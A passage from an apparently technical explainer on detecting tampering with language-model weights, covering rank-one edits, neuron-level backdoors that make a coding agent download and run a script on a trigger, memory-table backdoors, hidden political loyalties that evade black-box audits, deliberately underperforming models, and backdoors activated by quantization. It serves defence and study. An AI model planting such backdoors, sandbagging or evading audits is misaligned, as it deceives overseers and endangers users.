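| 1 | 2, 0, 1 | +0.1, +0.2, +0.2 | 2.1, 0.2, 1.2 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 0 | −0.1, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.9, 2.8, −0.2 |
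| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | +0.2, +0.4, +0.4 | 0.2, 1.4, 1.4 |

All nine weights have changed, and the matrix now returns Gitega for Burundi. The edit's effect on any other key depends on that key's overlap with Burundi's. Norway's key in this toy model is (2, 1, −2), which has an overlap of 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so Norway still gets exactly the same value as before, (2, 5, −1). Testing the matrix on Norway would therefore not reveal the edit.

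Rwanda's value does change, because its key, (1, 2, 1), has an overlap of 7 with Burundi's. It shifts seven-ninths as much as Burundi's value, from (3, 7, 3) to (3.7, 6.3, 4.4). In a real edit, C reduces such side effects on common keys but can't remove all of them.

In GPT-2 XL, W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. The 8,000 numbers in one column and one row therefore determine changes to as many as 10.2 million weights. A weight stays the same only if its entry in the column or the row is zero, or if rounding erases the change when the program saves the file.

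Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 statements from a standard editing benchmark. The model gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after. ROME did about as well as more elaborate methods that train a second network to predict the weight changes.

### Early edits that planted hidden behavior

Researchers had already planted backdoors with small changes. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes work from 2021 in which Yang and colleagues altered the numbers representing a single word. They did not need the model's training data, and the model kept its performance on clean inputs. In the standard version of BERT, an early language model, 768 of about 110 million numbers represent a given word.

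In 2023 the security company Mithril Security used rank-one editing to make GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, repeat one chosen falsehood. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Testers would have missed the falsehood unless they happened to ask about that topic, which makes the edit similar to a backdoor, though not one in the strict sense.

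*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's sleeper-agent research, describes the methods that followed. Some changed thousands of facts at once, and others made models comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. ROME-style edits lost exact control over the wording as the planted output got longer, which limited the danger to AI agents because a command with one wrong character usually fails.

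### Seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model

In November 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft showed that editing a model's weights could plant an exact command. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that he changed 10 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters, and set it to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent told the terminal to download and run an outside script.

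The paper's main result for the same model required editing only seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. Each neuron has three lists of weights, and each list typically has about 4,000 weights in a model of this size, so the edit covers roughly 84,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model's total. When the trigger was present in tests, the model's predictions contained the planted command at least 98.8% of the time.

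Zeng and colleagues used a harmless command that prints a fixed message. They measured success on recorded agent sessions, checking whether the model predicted each piece of the command when given the pieces before it. The 98.8% is therefore a rate of correct predictions, not a count of commands that a live agent ran. The command never appeared in sessions without a trigger, including the 2,169 in one of the two main tests. By the usual statistical rule, zero cases in 2,169 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 720, so the edited model might still occasionally produce the command without a trigger in heavy use.

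The method was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Editing six neurons produced the command in 51% of triggered sessions when the researchers fitted the edit to 23 recorded examples, and in 84% when they used 2,393. Agent programs also expect commands in different formats. When the researchers tried to cover several formats with one edit, the success rates were 26% and 75% for the two formats they had prepared for and 40% for one they had not. This would hinder an outsider who doesn't know which software will run the model, but not an employee of the company that runs it.

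For the 8-billion-parameter model, 23 examples were enough, and the calculation did not require a large cluster whose use an administrator might notice. Microsoft says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026, after Papailiopoulos asked it whether someone could plant a backdoor without retraining. The researchers then spent months developing and testing the idea. An insider who can write to the weight file may not need to be an expert in how models work internally.

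### Changes confined to a model's memory

In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested another small part of a model. Some new models include a large table of learned values. The model looks up entries using the most recent tokens, and a gate controls how strongly each entry affects the calculation. The researchers did not change the rest of the model.

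The researchers first built a small model of 14.2 million parameters to choose among five tools. With the trigger, the altered model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time. Without the trigger, it chose that tool 0.1% of the time and kept 99.6% accuracy on the ordinary task. When they restored the original memory values or closed the gates, the attack succeeded at most 0.32% of the time, so the behavior depended on the memory.

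The second test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with about 176 billion parameters. The researchers changed 0.019% of them, all in six blocks that connect the memory table to the rest of the model. The paper reports this figure for the large model, although Help Net Security links it to the controlled experiment. With the trigger, the altered model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in HarmBench and 64.0% of those in AdvBench, two standard test sets. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%. The researchers trained a separate altered version for each set, so no single version produced both results.

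Unlike ROME, this method needs training, though only of a small part of the model. The share of weights changed is a poor guide to the effect. The 0.019% is about 33 million weights, roughly 400 times as many as in Microsoft's seven neurons, yet the attack succeeded less often. The two attacks had different goals, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but a rule that excluded changes below 0.01% of the weights would miss the Microsoft edit.

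Some designs let a developer store and distribute the memory separately from the rest of the model, so a laboratory that signs and checks only the main weights would miss a replaced memory table. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps the memory in its ordinary weight files, so changing the memory changes those files' digests. Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim accepts the altered file and do not study how an attacker might get past a check. They provide a program that compares the memory with a trusted reference before loading.

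### Why benchmark scores miss an edit

A benchmark averages a model's performance over questions that almost never contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, a test of 10,000 such inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the one bad answer would lower the average by at most 0.01 percentage points, and testers would notice it only if they read that answer.

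An edit could still be detectable if it damaged the model's ordinary abilities. Zeng and colleagues checked for such damage in two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a different trigger. They used questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, none of which contained a trigger.

| Test | Original model | First edited version | Second edited version |
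|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Chance could easily explain the 4.5-point drop on Terminal-Bench. The original solved 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version solved 37, with one attempt per task. A score of 46.6% on 88 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. Detecting a true 4.5-point drop would take about 1,900 independent attempts by each version, assuming an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance threshold.

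The AIME 2026 scores barely moved, but on AIME 2025 the first edited version lost 4.2 points, almost as much as on Terminal-Bench. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the researchers sampled eight answers to each, so chance could explain that drop too. Since none of the scores rose, editing probably made this model slightly worse, but the evidence is weak. The researchers published these before-and-after scores for the 27-billion-parameter model, not for the 8-billion-parameter model, where the attack worked best.

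A reviewer would have an even harder time than the researchers, who knew which version was the original. Scores can move by a few points in either direction because of randomness in the model's answers or late changes that laboratories make for good reasons. Neither a lower score nor an equal one therefore shows whether anyone tampered with the weights.

Comparing digests avoids both problems, because any edit changes the digest, however well the attacker preserved the model's abilities.

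### When tampering is easy to notice

Banerjee and Aarne expect tampering to show up as zeroed weights or a jump in the loss. Those signs can reveal what they call sabotage (trying to make the model worse) but not necessarily what they call subversion (making it serve the attacker).

The Microsoft results show how far the loss test reaches. The researchers measured the average shift in the model's next-token predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero if the two models predict identically. On text drawn from the original model p, the edited model q has a higher expected loss, and the rise equals that divergence:

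Expected loss of q − expected loss of p = KL(p‖q)

One version of the edit to the 8-billion-parameter model, made by calculation alone, had a divergence of 2.8 on sessions without the trigger. Large models often have a loss of around 2 on ordinary text, so a rise of that size would be obvious in the logs. The researchers then refined the edit with a brief training run limited to the edited weights, which reduced the divergence to 0.0022. A developer who records the loss to two decimal places would probably not see a change that small.

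Looking for zeros would not help either, because the edited neurons contain nonzero numbers. Some of these numbers are unusually large or small compared with their neighbors, though, and Zeng and colleagues tested whether this reveals an edit when no original is available. They gave two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones, and had them inspect each file for up to two hours without telling them where to look.

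Astra correctly identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and gave no verdict on the rest. It gave a verdict on only one clean checkpoint, and that verdict was wrong. Opus 5.5 recognized 96 of the 103 clean checkpoints but also called 47 edited ones clean. A statistical detector that an AI agent helped design did better in a separate test, flagging 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagging 3 of 31 clean ones.

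False alarms would be a serious problem for a platform that hosts many models. If 1 in 1,000 uploaded models had such an edit, the detector would raise more than 100 false alarms for each edited model it caught. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam, the skeptic quoted earlier, told ITPro that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The paper provides the detection rates that he said were missing from Microsoft's article, but his objection still holds because all the edited checkpoints came from one technique applied to three base models. The detector also examines only the last feed-forward layer, while Meng and colleagues believe that a fact could be inserted into any of the middle layers.

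This guesswork is unnecessary if the approved copy is available. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights. Subtracting one set from the other gives zero everywhere except where someone made a change, as the table shows for the three cases.

| Change | Weights affected | Share of the model | Where the difference appears |
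|---|---|---|---|
| One corrected fact in GPT-2 XL | Up to 10.2 million | 0.7% | One matrix |
| Seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B | About 84,000 | 0.001% | Seven neurons in the last feed-forward layer |
| Memory change in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | About 33 million | 0.019% | Six blocks of weights |

The comparison is this simple only if the release should contain exactly the approved weights. If the team has fine-tuned the model since approval, most weights will differ for a legitimate reason. Microsoft suggests looking for a few neurons that changed a lot, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. This would work for Microsoft's own kind of edit, but a ROME edit spreads small changes across a whole matrix and could be much harder to detect.

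## Checking merged adapters and comparing weight files

Comparing digests is enough only when the weights were not supposed to change. Even a proper merge changes the digest, so someone could use an approved merge to hide a different adapter or an extra edit. To detect either one, a reviewer has to compare the weights themselves.

### How a merge changes the weights

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). As Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, explain, training leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A. Their product has the same shape as W, and the merge adds it:

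W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the adapter's rank. Rank-One Model Editing, described in the previous section, makes a change of the same form with r = 1.

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W consists of two matrices, B and A, with 65,536 values each. Together they have 131,072 values, 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W. Merging the adapter may change nearly all the weights in W, but those 131,072 values determine every change. At 16 bits each, they take up 262 kilobytes, so a laboratory can easily keep the approved adapter for later comparison.

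It should keep the adapter's configuration file too. Merging software normally multiplies BA by a scaling factor from that file before adding it to W. Someone who doubled the factor would double every change the adapter makes to W without altering B or A.

A team can avoid the problem by shipping the adapter as a separate file. The original weights then keep their approved digest, the adapter has its own, and the serving software adds BA during each calculation. This takes a little extra computing, but one copy of the model can work with many adapters. Li and colleagues advise testing a separate adapter with the model in the form that will be deployed, because an adapter that looks harmless with the full-precision model can misbehave once that model is compressed.

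### Comparing the shipped weights with the approved ones

The reviewer needs the approved checkpoint, the approved adapter with its configuration, and the merged weights at full precision, before quantization. A short program loads the approved checkpoint and the merged weights and subtracts one from the other, layer by layer.

The adapter's configuration lists the matrices it changes. Many adapters leave some parts of the model alone, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers. The difference should be exactly zero in every matrix not on the list, so even one nonzero entry there cannot come from the approved merge.

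This check should have no tolerance, because a threshold would hide any edit small enough to stay below it. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 0.000001, which is reasonable for studying how widely training spreads its changes. By that measure, fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on math problems changed 14.63% of its weights, or about 1.2 billion. The same training changed 27.54% of a Llama model's weights and 31.46% of a Mistral model's. An unapproved full fine-tune would therefore be obvious even with that threshold.

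For the matrices on the list, the reviewer repeats the merge from the approved checkpoint and adapter and compares the result with the shipped weights. With the same software version, number format and hardware, the two should normally match bit for bit. If they do, their digests also match and the reviewer can stop.

Other hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of a 32-bit sum. When the software rounds the sum to 16 bits, this difference occasionally moves a weight to the neighboring value. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring values are 65,536 times as far apart as in the 32-bit format. If the sums differ by about one 32-bit step, roughly one weight in 65,536 will differ after rounding, or about 256 weights in the example matrix, each by a single 16-bit step. A reviewer who cannot reproduce the merge exactly should write down a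 bound like this one before looking at the result.

### Estimating the rank of a difference

If the two merges differ by more than the bound allows, the structure of the difference gives a clue to its cause. Any matrix can be written as a sum of products of one column and one row, and its rank is the smallest number of products needed. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into these products and gives the size of each, called a singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

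The table shows what the reviewer would find after subtracting the recomputed merge from the shipped weights.

| What happened | Singular values that stand out in one matrix |
|---|---|
| Honest merge | None |
| Someone added a rank-one edit | One |
| Someone edited seven neurons | Up to seven |
| Someone changed the scaling factor | Up to 16 |
| Someone merged a different rank-16 adapter | Up to 32 |
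| Someone trained the whole model further | Many, usually with no clear cutoff |

A reviewer without the approved adapter can still subtract the approved checkpoint from the shipped weights. Merging only a rank-16 adapter would leave 16 singular values that stand out in the difference, and a seventeenth would suggest a further edit. This test is much weaker than checking against the adapter itself, because a malicious rank-16 adapter would pass, as would the approved adapter merged with a changed scaling factor.

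Rounding raises the rank of the difference between the shipped and approved weights. Suppose the weights in the example are around 0.01, where neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart. Saving the merged matrix moves each weight by up to 0.00003. These errors follow no pattern, so the difference has a rank of about 4,096 instead of 16. However, errors without a pattern produce only small singular values. The largest is about twice the errors' standard deviation times the square root of 4,096, or 0.002. If the adapter changes a typical weight by 0.0001, its 16 singular values average about 0.1, some 45 times as large, so they are still easy to count.

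The count fails for weaker adapters. If a typical change is only 0.00001, rounding erases more than 99% of the changes and enlarges the rest to a full rounding step. The difference then has no recognizable rank, although most of the adapter's effect is lost too. Rounding errors would also hide an unapproved edit with a singular value below 0.002. Such an edit is far weaker than the adapter in this example, but small edits in many layers might add up. Repeating the merge avoids this problem because the recomputed weights are rounded the same way.

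The bound has to limit how many weights differ as well as how far each one deviates. Moving all 16.8 million weights by one step each, in a suitable pattern of increases and decreases, would amount to a rank-one edit with a singular value of 0.25, more than twice the adapter's largest.

### Finding out what an unexplained change does

Singular values show the size and shape of a weight change but not its purpose. Several recent methods are meant to infer the purpose by comparing the behavior or internal calculations of two versions of a model.

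Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference at each position. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the training had taught. The results often reflected the training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and when the difference was added, its joke about a barista became one about a cat café.

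The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the training. The agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 test models, using at most five prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method also worked when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the raw pretrained model it came from, which would help an outsider who has only the public original.

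The method worked this well partly because the training was narrow. When the researchers added one unrelated document for every ten training documents, the traces faded considerably. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Broad training, the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A loyalty mixed into ordinary fine-tuning data would be much harder to detect than the cat preference.

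Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) made progress on the diluted cases in *Diff Mining* by comparing only the models' outputs. At each position in a sample of web text, they subtracted the original model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score and listed the tokens whose scores had risen most. They then counted which tokens were listed most often. For a model trained on false claims about cake baking and computer code, the method produced separate groups of words about cakes and about coding. Another group contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

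This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every level of dilution tested, up to two unrelated documents for each training document. On models trained to have hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. This is a useful start, given how hard such audits have been. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier exercise with 52 hidden biases in which some teams failed even after tens of hours. In another exercise, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified one correctly.

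Both versions must use the same tokenizer, and the auditor needs the full list of scores, which companies selling access to closed models rarely provide. A reviewer inside the laboratory would have the tokenizer and the scores.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how its training changed it. They demonstrated it in two proof-of-concept settings, hidden behaviors and newly learned knowledge. Because the altered model writes the description, a reviewer should use it as a lead to investigate, not as proof that the model has no problems.

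None of these methods can clear a release, but an unexplained change should still stop one, even if nobody can work out what the change does.

### Tracing a model's ancestry without a trusted copy

A company that downloads a model from a volunteer, or an auditor called in after the approved copy has disappeared, may have no reference weights to subtract from the file's weights. They can still try to identify which known model the file descends from.

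In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that compares two models with each other or one model with a database of about 150 known ones. It checks the configuration files first. If those are inconclusive, it compares five properties of the weights, including the geometry of the token table, the small layers that rescale numbers between calculations, and the weight values themselves.

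Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, including merged adapters and quantized copies, and it misjudged four. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which implies that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco says all four errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. Such changes explain the missed pairs but not the false match.

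The larger problem for checking a release is that Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* tests for shared ancestry, not identity. Cisco chose properties that survive fine-tuning so that the kit would still recognize a modified model, but a reviewer looking for an unapproved modification needs properties that change when the model does. According to the kit's documentation, when the architecture details match, that match alone sets the score, and the weights don't affect the verdict. An edited copy of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the model in which Microsoft's researchers planted a command, would have the same architecture as the original, so the kit would report a "Confirmed Match".

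Even ancestry is hard to establish from the weights of a single model. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the kit's weight comparison on 22 NVIDIA models, including Nemotron-Terminal-8B, whose documentation traces them to Alibaba's Qwen. For each one, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalog of 184. On average, 20.9% of these were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalog. But the share ranged from 7% to 33% across individual models, and the range was the same for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. They conclude that similar weights alone do not prove descent.

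The kit can still expose a false claim, for example when a publisher says it trained a model from scratch but the weights closely resemble someone else's. If the kit identifies a public ancestor, the reviewer can download it and apply the comparison methods above. The difference will then include all the legitimate training done since that ancestor, so any unwanted change will be harder to isolate.

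### Auditing by conversation alone

An auditor with no reference model and no access to the weights can only test a model by prompting it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested how well this works with different amounts of inside information. The researchers used rank-16 adapters to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to favor a particular politician by encouraging users toward extreme acts, including political violence, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician.

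The training included conversations in which the model refused users who were not extremists, or who were extremists but supported a different politician. This largely limited the loyalty to the intended cases. On new test conversations, all three models showed it in about 70% of the cases where it was meant to appear, at most 2.5% of cases where the user's views did not fit the condition, and at most 1% of cases involving a different politician. On ordinary conversations, their predictions stayed almost identical to the original model's, with a KL divergence below 0.006.

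The researchers then tried five scripted methods on each model, including asking direct questions, starting the model's answer for it, and having the model write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate of the scripted methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
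| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician it favors | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Used only to confirm the loyalty |

Directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model gave the highest rate, 17% (five of 30 answers). With only 30 answers, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. However, a real auditor would rarely start with as much information as level 3 or 4 provides.

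Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, holds whole conversations with a model but did little better. Its scores for the trained models were close to those for untrained ones through level 4. At level 5, people reading the transcripts found the loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three trained models. They also found similar behavior in 70% of conversations with the smallest untrained model, because that model was willing to help extremists. An auditor who triggered the behavior would still have to show that it favored one person.

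Testing every combination is impractical. With 100 plausible politicians, 100 plausible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations, and someone would have to judge them all.

The researchers did find the loyalty by checking the training data. They mixed their harmful examples with ordinary conversations and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning 100 random transcripts from each mixture were, on a scale of 1 to 5. When one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven top-rated transcripts came from the harmful set. At one in 16, three of the five did, and at one in 32, one of the three did. Reading only the top-rated transcripts would have turned up at least one harmful example in each mixture. Conversational audits of the models trained on these mixtures still detected almost nothing.

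The examples were easy to recognize because they encouraged violence. Training data for a loyalty that only tilts product recommendations would look much more harmless, and the researchers warn that an attacker could design data to get past such a monitor. They did not try methods that look inside the model, though they expect these to work better. The auditors also did not compare the weights with those of the original Qwen models, which are public. That comparison would have shown immediately that someone had changed the weights.

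Monitoring also requires someone to hand over the training data. A laboratory can refuse to merge any adapter whose training data it has not reviewed, but a person who swaps in a different adapter during the merge will not submit its data. Reviewers would see the approved adapter's data and find nothing wrong, and only repeating the merge would expose the swap.

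## Quantization and format conversion

A reviewer can check a merge by repeating it and confirming that the weights match. Quantization is harder to check against the approved checkpoint because it deliberately changes almost every weight. The reviewer has to determine whether the weights changed only as rounding should change them, and whether the rounded model still behaves like the one that passed the tests.

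### Rounding with a scale

The simplest method divides each weight w by a number called the scale, s, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The file stores that whole number, and the software that runs the model multiplies it by the scale again:

stored weight = s × round(w / s)

With a scale of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 become 2.6 and 3.4. Both round to 3, which converts back to 0.3. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 ends up as 0.3, so its original value can't be recovered from the compressed file.

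The number of bits limits how fine the scale can be. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7, so a scale of 0.1 covers weights from −0.8 to 0.7. Eight bits can represent 256 whole numbers, so a scale of 0.00625 covers about the same range. The weight 0.26 then comes back as 0.2625 and 0.34 as 0.3375, so the two weights remain distinct.

If all the weights shared one scale, a single unusually large weight would make that scale coarse for the rest, so the software usually stores a separate scale for each small group of weights. In a common 4-bit layout, each group of 64 weights has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, which add half a bit per weight. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes about 39 gigabytes, instead of the 35 it would take at 4 bits.

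### 8-bit, 4-bit and GGUF formats

Formats with the same number of bits can round differently. LLM.int8(), a widely used 8-bit method, keeps unusually large weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest. NF4, a 4-bit method, spaces its 16 values more closely near zero, where most weights lie, than at the extremes. AWQ and GPTQ, which people mostly use at 4 bits, run sample text through the model to decide how to round, so the result also depends on that text.

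GGUF is a file format that can hold weights in many types. The number in a type's name gives its nominal bits per weight, but the actual average can be higher. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), a study of small chat models, reports averages of 8.51 bits per weight for Q8_0 and 5.00 for Q4_K_M. A GGUF file also contains the chat template, which needs a separate check.

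Converting 16-bit weights from one file format to another without compressing them should preserve every value, so the reviewer can convert the file back, subtract the approved weights and expect every difference to be exactly zero.

### Why a test at full precision does not cover the compressed model

Many different unquantized models produce the same quantized file. In bfloat16, about 50 values lie between 0.25 and 0.35, and quantizing with a scale of 0.1 rounds all of them to 0.3. Ten weights stored as 0.3 could therefore have come from about 50¹⁰, or almost 10¹⁷, combinations of original values, and a real model has billions of weights.

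Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, call the set of all full-precision models that share one compressed form a quantization behavioral equivalence class. Despite the name, they prove that models in the same class need not behave alike. Their argument has three steps:

1. Pick one weight that can move within its rounding interval and that affects at least one of the model's output scores. Hold every other weight fixed.
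2. Move that weight within the interval. The scores change continuously with the weight, so two positions give different scores on the same input.
3. Both positions round to the same stored value, so the two models have identical compressed files.

Compressing a model slightly changes the scores it gives to possible answers, which can change its answer when two were nearly tied. Two different originals can also compress to the same model. If they answer an input differently, the compressed model must disagree with at least one of them, because it gives only one answer to each input when run without randomness. Passing a test at full precision therefore doesn't guarantee that the compressed version would pass it.

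The proposition is modest, since moving a single weight by a fraction of a rounding step would rarely matter in practice. It leaves open how much the behavior can diverge when someone sets billions of weights with the rounding in mind. Dardini and colleagues tested this experimentally.

### Models prepared to misbehave after compression

The researchers prepared two translation models, Meta's NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion weights and M2M100 with 1.2 billion, to translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. The models translated friend-or-foe terms correctly at full precision, but after compression they often reversed these terms, turning a confirmed enemy into a confirmed ally. The table also gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

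| Model | Form | Friend-or-foe terms reversed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full precision | 0% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | Full precision | 0% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit | 85.02% | 31.30 |

A second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have about a billion weights each, to summarize political texts. A separate classifier scored how far each summary leaned left or right on a scale from 0 to 1. Quantization moved Llama's average score to the right by 0.29 at 8 bits and 0.33 at 4 bits, and Gemma's by 0.22 and 0.24. These shifts are relative to the full-precision versions, which may not have been neutral.

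Compression also lowered the models' general quality. The translation models lost between 2 and 6 BLEU points, and the other two lost between 1 and 6 percentage points on knowledge questions about law and politics. Dardini and colleagues concede that stricter acceptance tests might detect this loss. Their discussion places it at full precision, but in their scores it appears after compression, so a laboratory would see it only by testing the compressed model. Even then, the loss can be hard to recognize as a sign of tampering, because compressing an untampered model also lowers quality somewhat. The 4-bit M2M100 reversed 85% of the terms but lost only 2.12 BLEU points.

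The experiments show that the effect is possible, but the exact rates are less informative. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment once, with models of about a billion weights. They also used the same template-based procedure to generate the military messages for the training and test sets, which may have made the reversal easier to learn than it would be with real messages.

The attack depended heavily on guessing the compression method correctly. In another test, the researchers prepared the translation models for 8-bit compression and then compressed them in other ways.

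| Model | 8-bit, as targeted | NF4 | Two other 4-bit settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 83.99% | 46.33% | 5.12% |
| M2M100 | 86.44% | 5.46% | About 6.2% |

The political slant disappeared or nearly disappeared under every 4-bit method. NLLB's 83.99% is also well above the 55.96% it scored in 8-bit form in the main experiment, which is another reason to treat these rates as rough.

Changing the compression method would hinder some attackers but not others. An outsider who uploads a model to a public site has to guess how people will compress it, but an insider at the laboratory can look up the format in the release plan. A modified attack raised NLLB's rate under NF4 from 46.33% to 71.75%, though it barely helped with M2M100.

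A complicated format doesn't protect a model from attacks that take effect when it is compressed. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first such attack on GGUF, tested on three models and nine GGUF data types. The full-precision and compressed models differed by 88.7 points in writing insecure code, 85.0 in inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 in refusing harmless requests.

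### How ordinary compression changes refusals

Compression can also unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which would have passed a quality-only check because its quality score rose by 8.49 points, even though its refusal rate fell by 68.18 points.

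Seven of the nine dangerous cases were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. By the AI judge's count, the refusal rate changed by no more than 2.73 points in any GGUF copy with a nominal four bits or more. Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 of the answers as a check on the first judge, and its labels didn't change the classification of any dangerous case. No human checked the labels, and the tests used only single-turn prompts in English.

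Kaya found that 4-bit compression can shift refusals in opposite directions in different models. In one test, he wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The default 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. In another test, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

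To find the cause, Kaya made copies with random errors as large as the rounding errors. The changes in these copies averaged close to zero. When he reversed the sign of the real rounding errors, the estimated shift also reversed, though neither reversed copy on its own differed significantly from the original. He concluded that the shift depends on the pattern of the rounding errors, not their size. A Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed no shift, while another copy at the same 5.00 bits per weight did.

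The two studies also got different results for the same model and method. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 20.91 points fewer harmful requests than the original. Kaya's GPTQ copy was slightly safer than the original, complying with 5.2 points fewer jailbreak prompts. The studies used different software and different prompts, and either difference could explain the gap. A reviewer therefore can't clear a release by citing someone else's results for "Llama at 4 bits".

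Some compression happens only while the model is running. Serving software stores intermediate results from the conversation in the KV cache, and may compress it to save memory. This doesn't change the weights, so comparing digests can't reveal it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the effect on 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B refused 38.4% of them, slightly more than the 37.5% it refused before. But 15.8% of the requests it had refused now succeeded. That works out to 19 newly successful requests and 22 newly refused ones. With a 2-bit cache, the refusal rate fell to 6.6%.

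### Testing the compressed model

A laboratory should run its safety tests on the exact files it will ship, in the format and with the serving settings customers will use. Dardini and colleagues say this would have exposed the planted behavior in all of their experiments. That is true of tests that look for the behavior, but on an ordinary translation benchmark the model would have lost only a few points.

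Each format needs its own test run. Kadadekar offers a first screen to reduce the amount of full testing. Compressed copies that refused less often also tended to word their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on this variation flagged all ten dangerous or borderline copies for full testing and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. Kadadekar tuned the score on those same copies, so it needs recalibration for other models and can't replace the safety tests.

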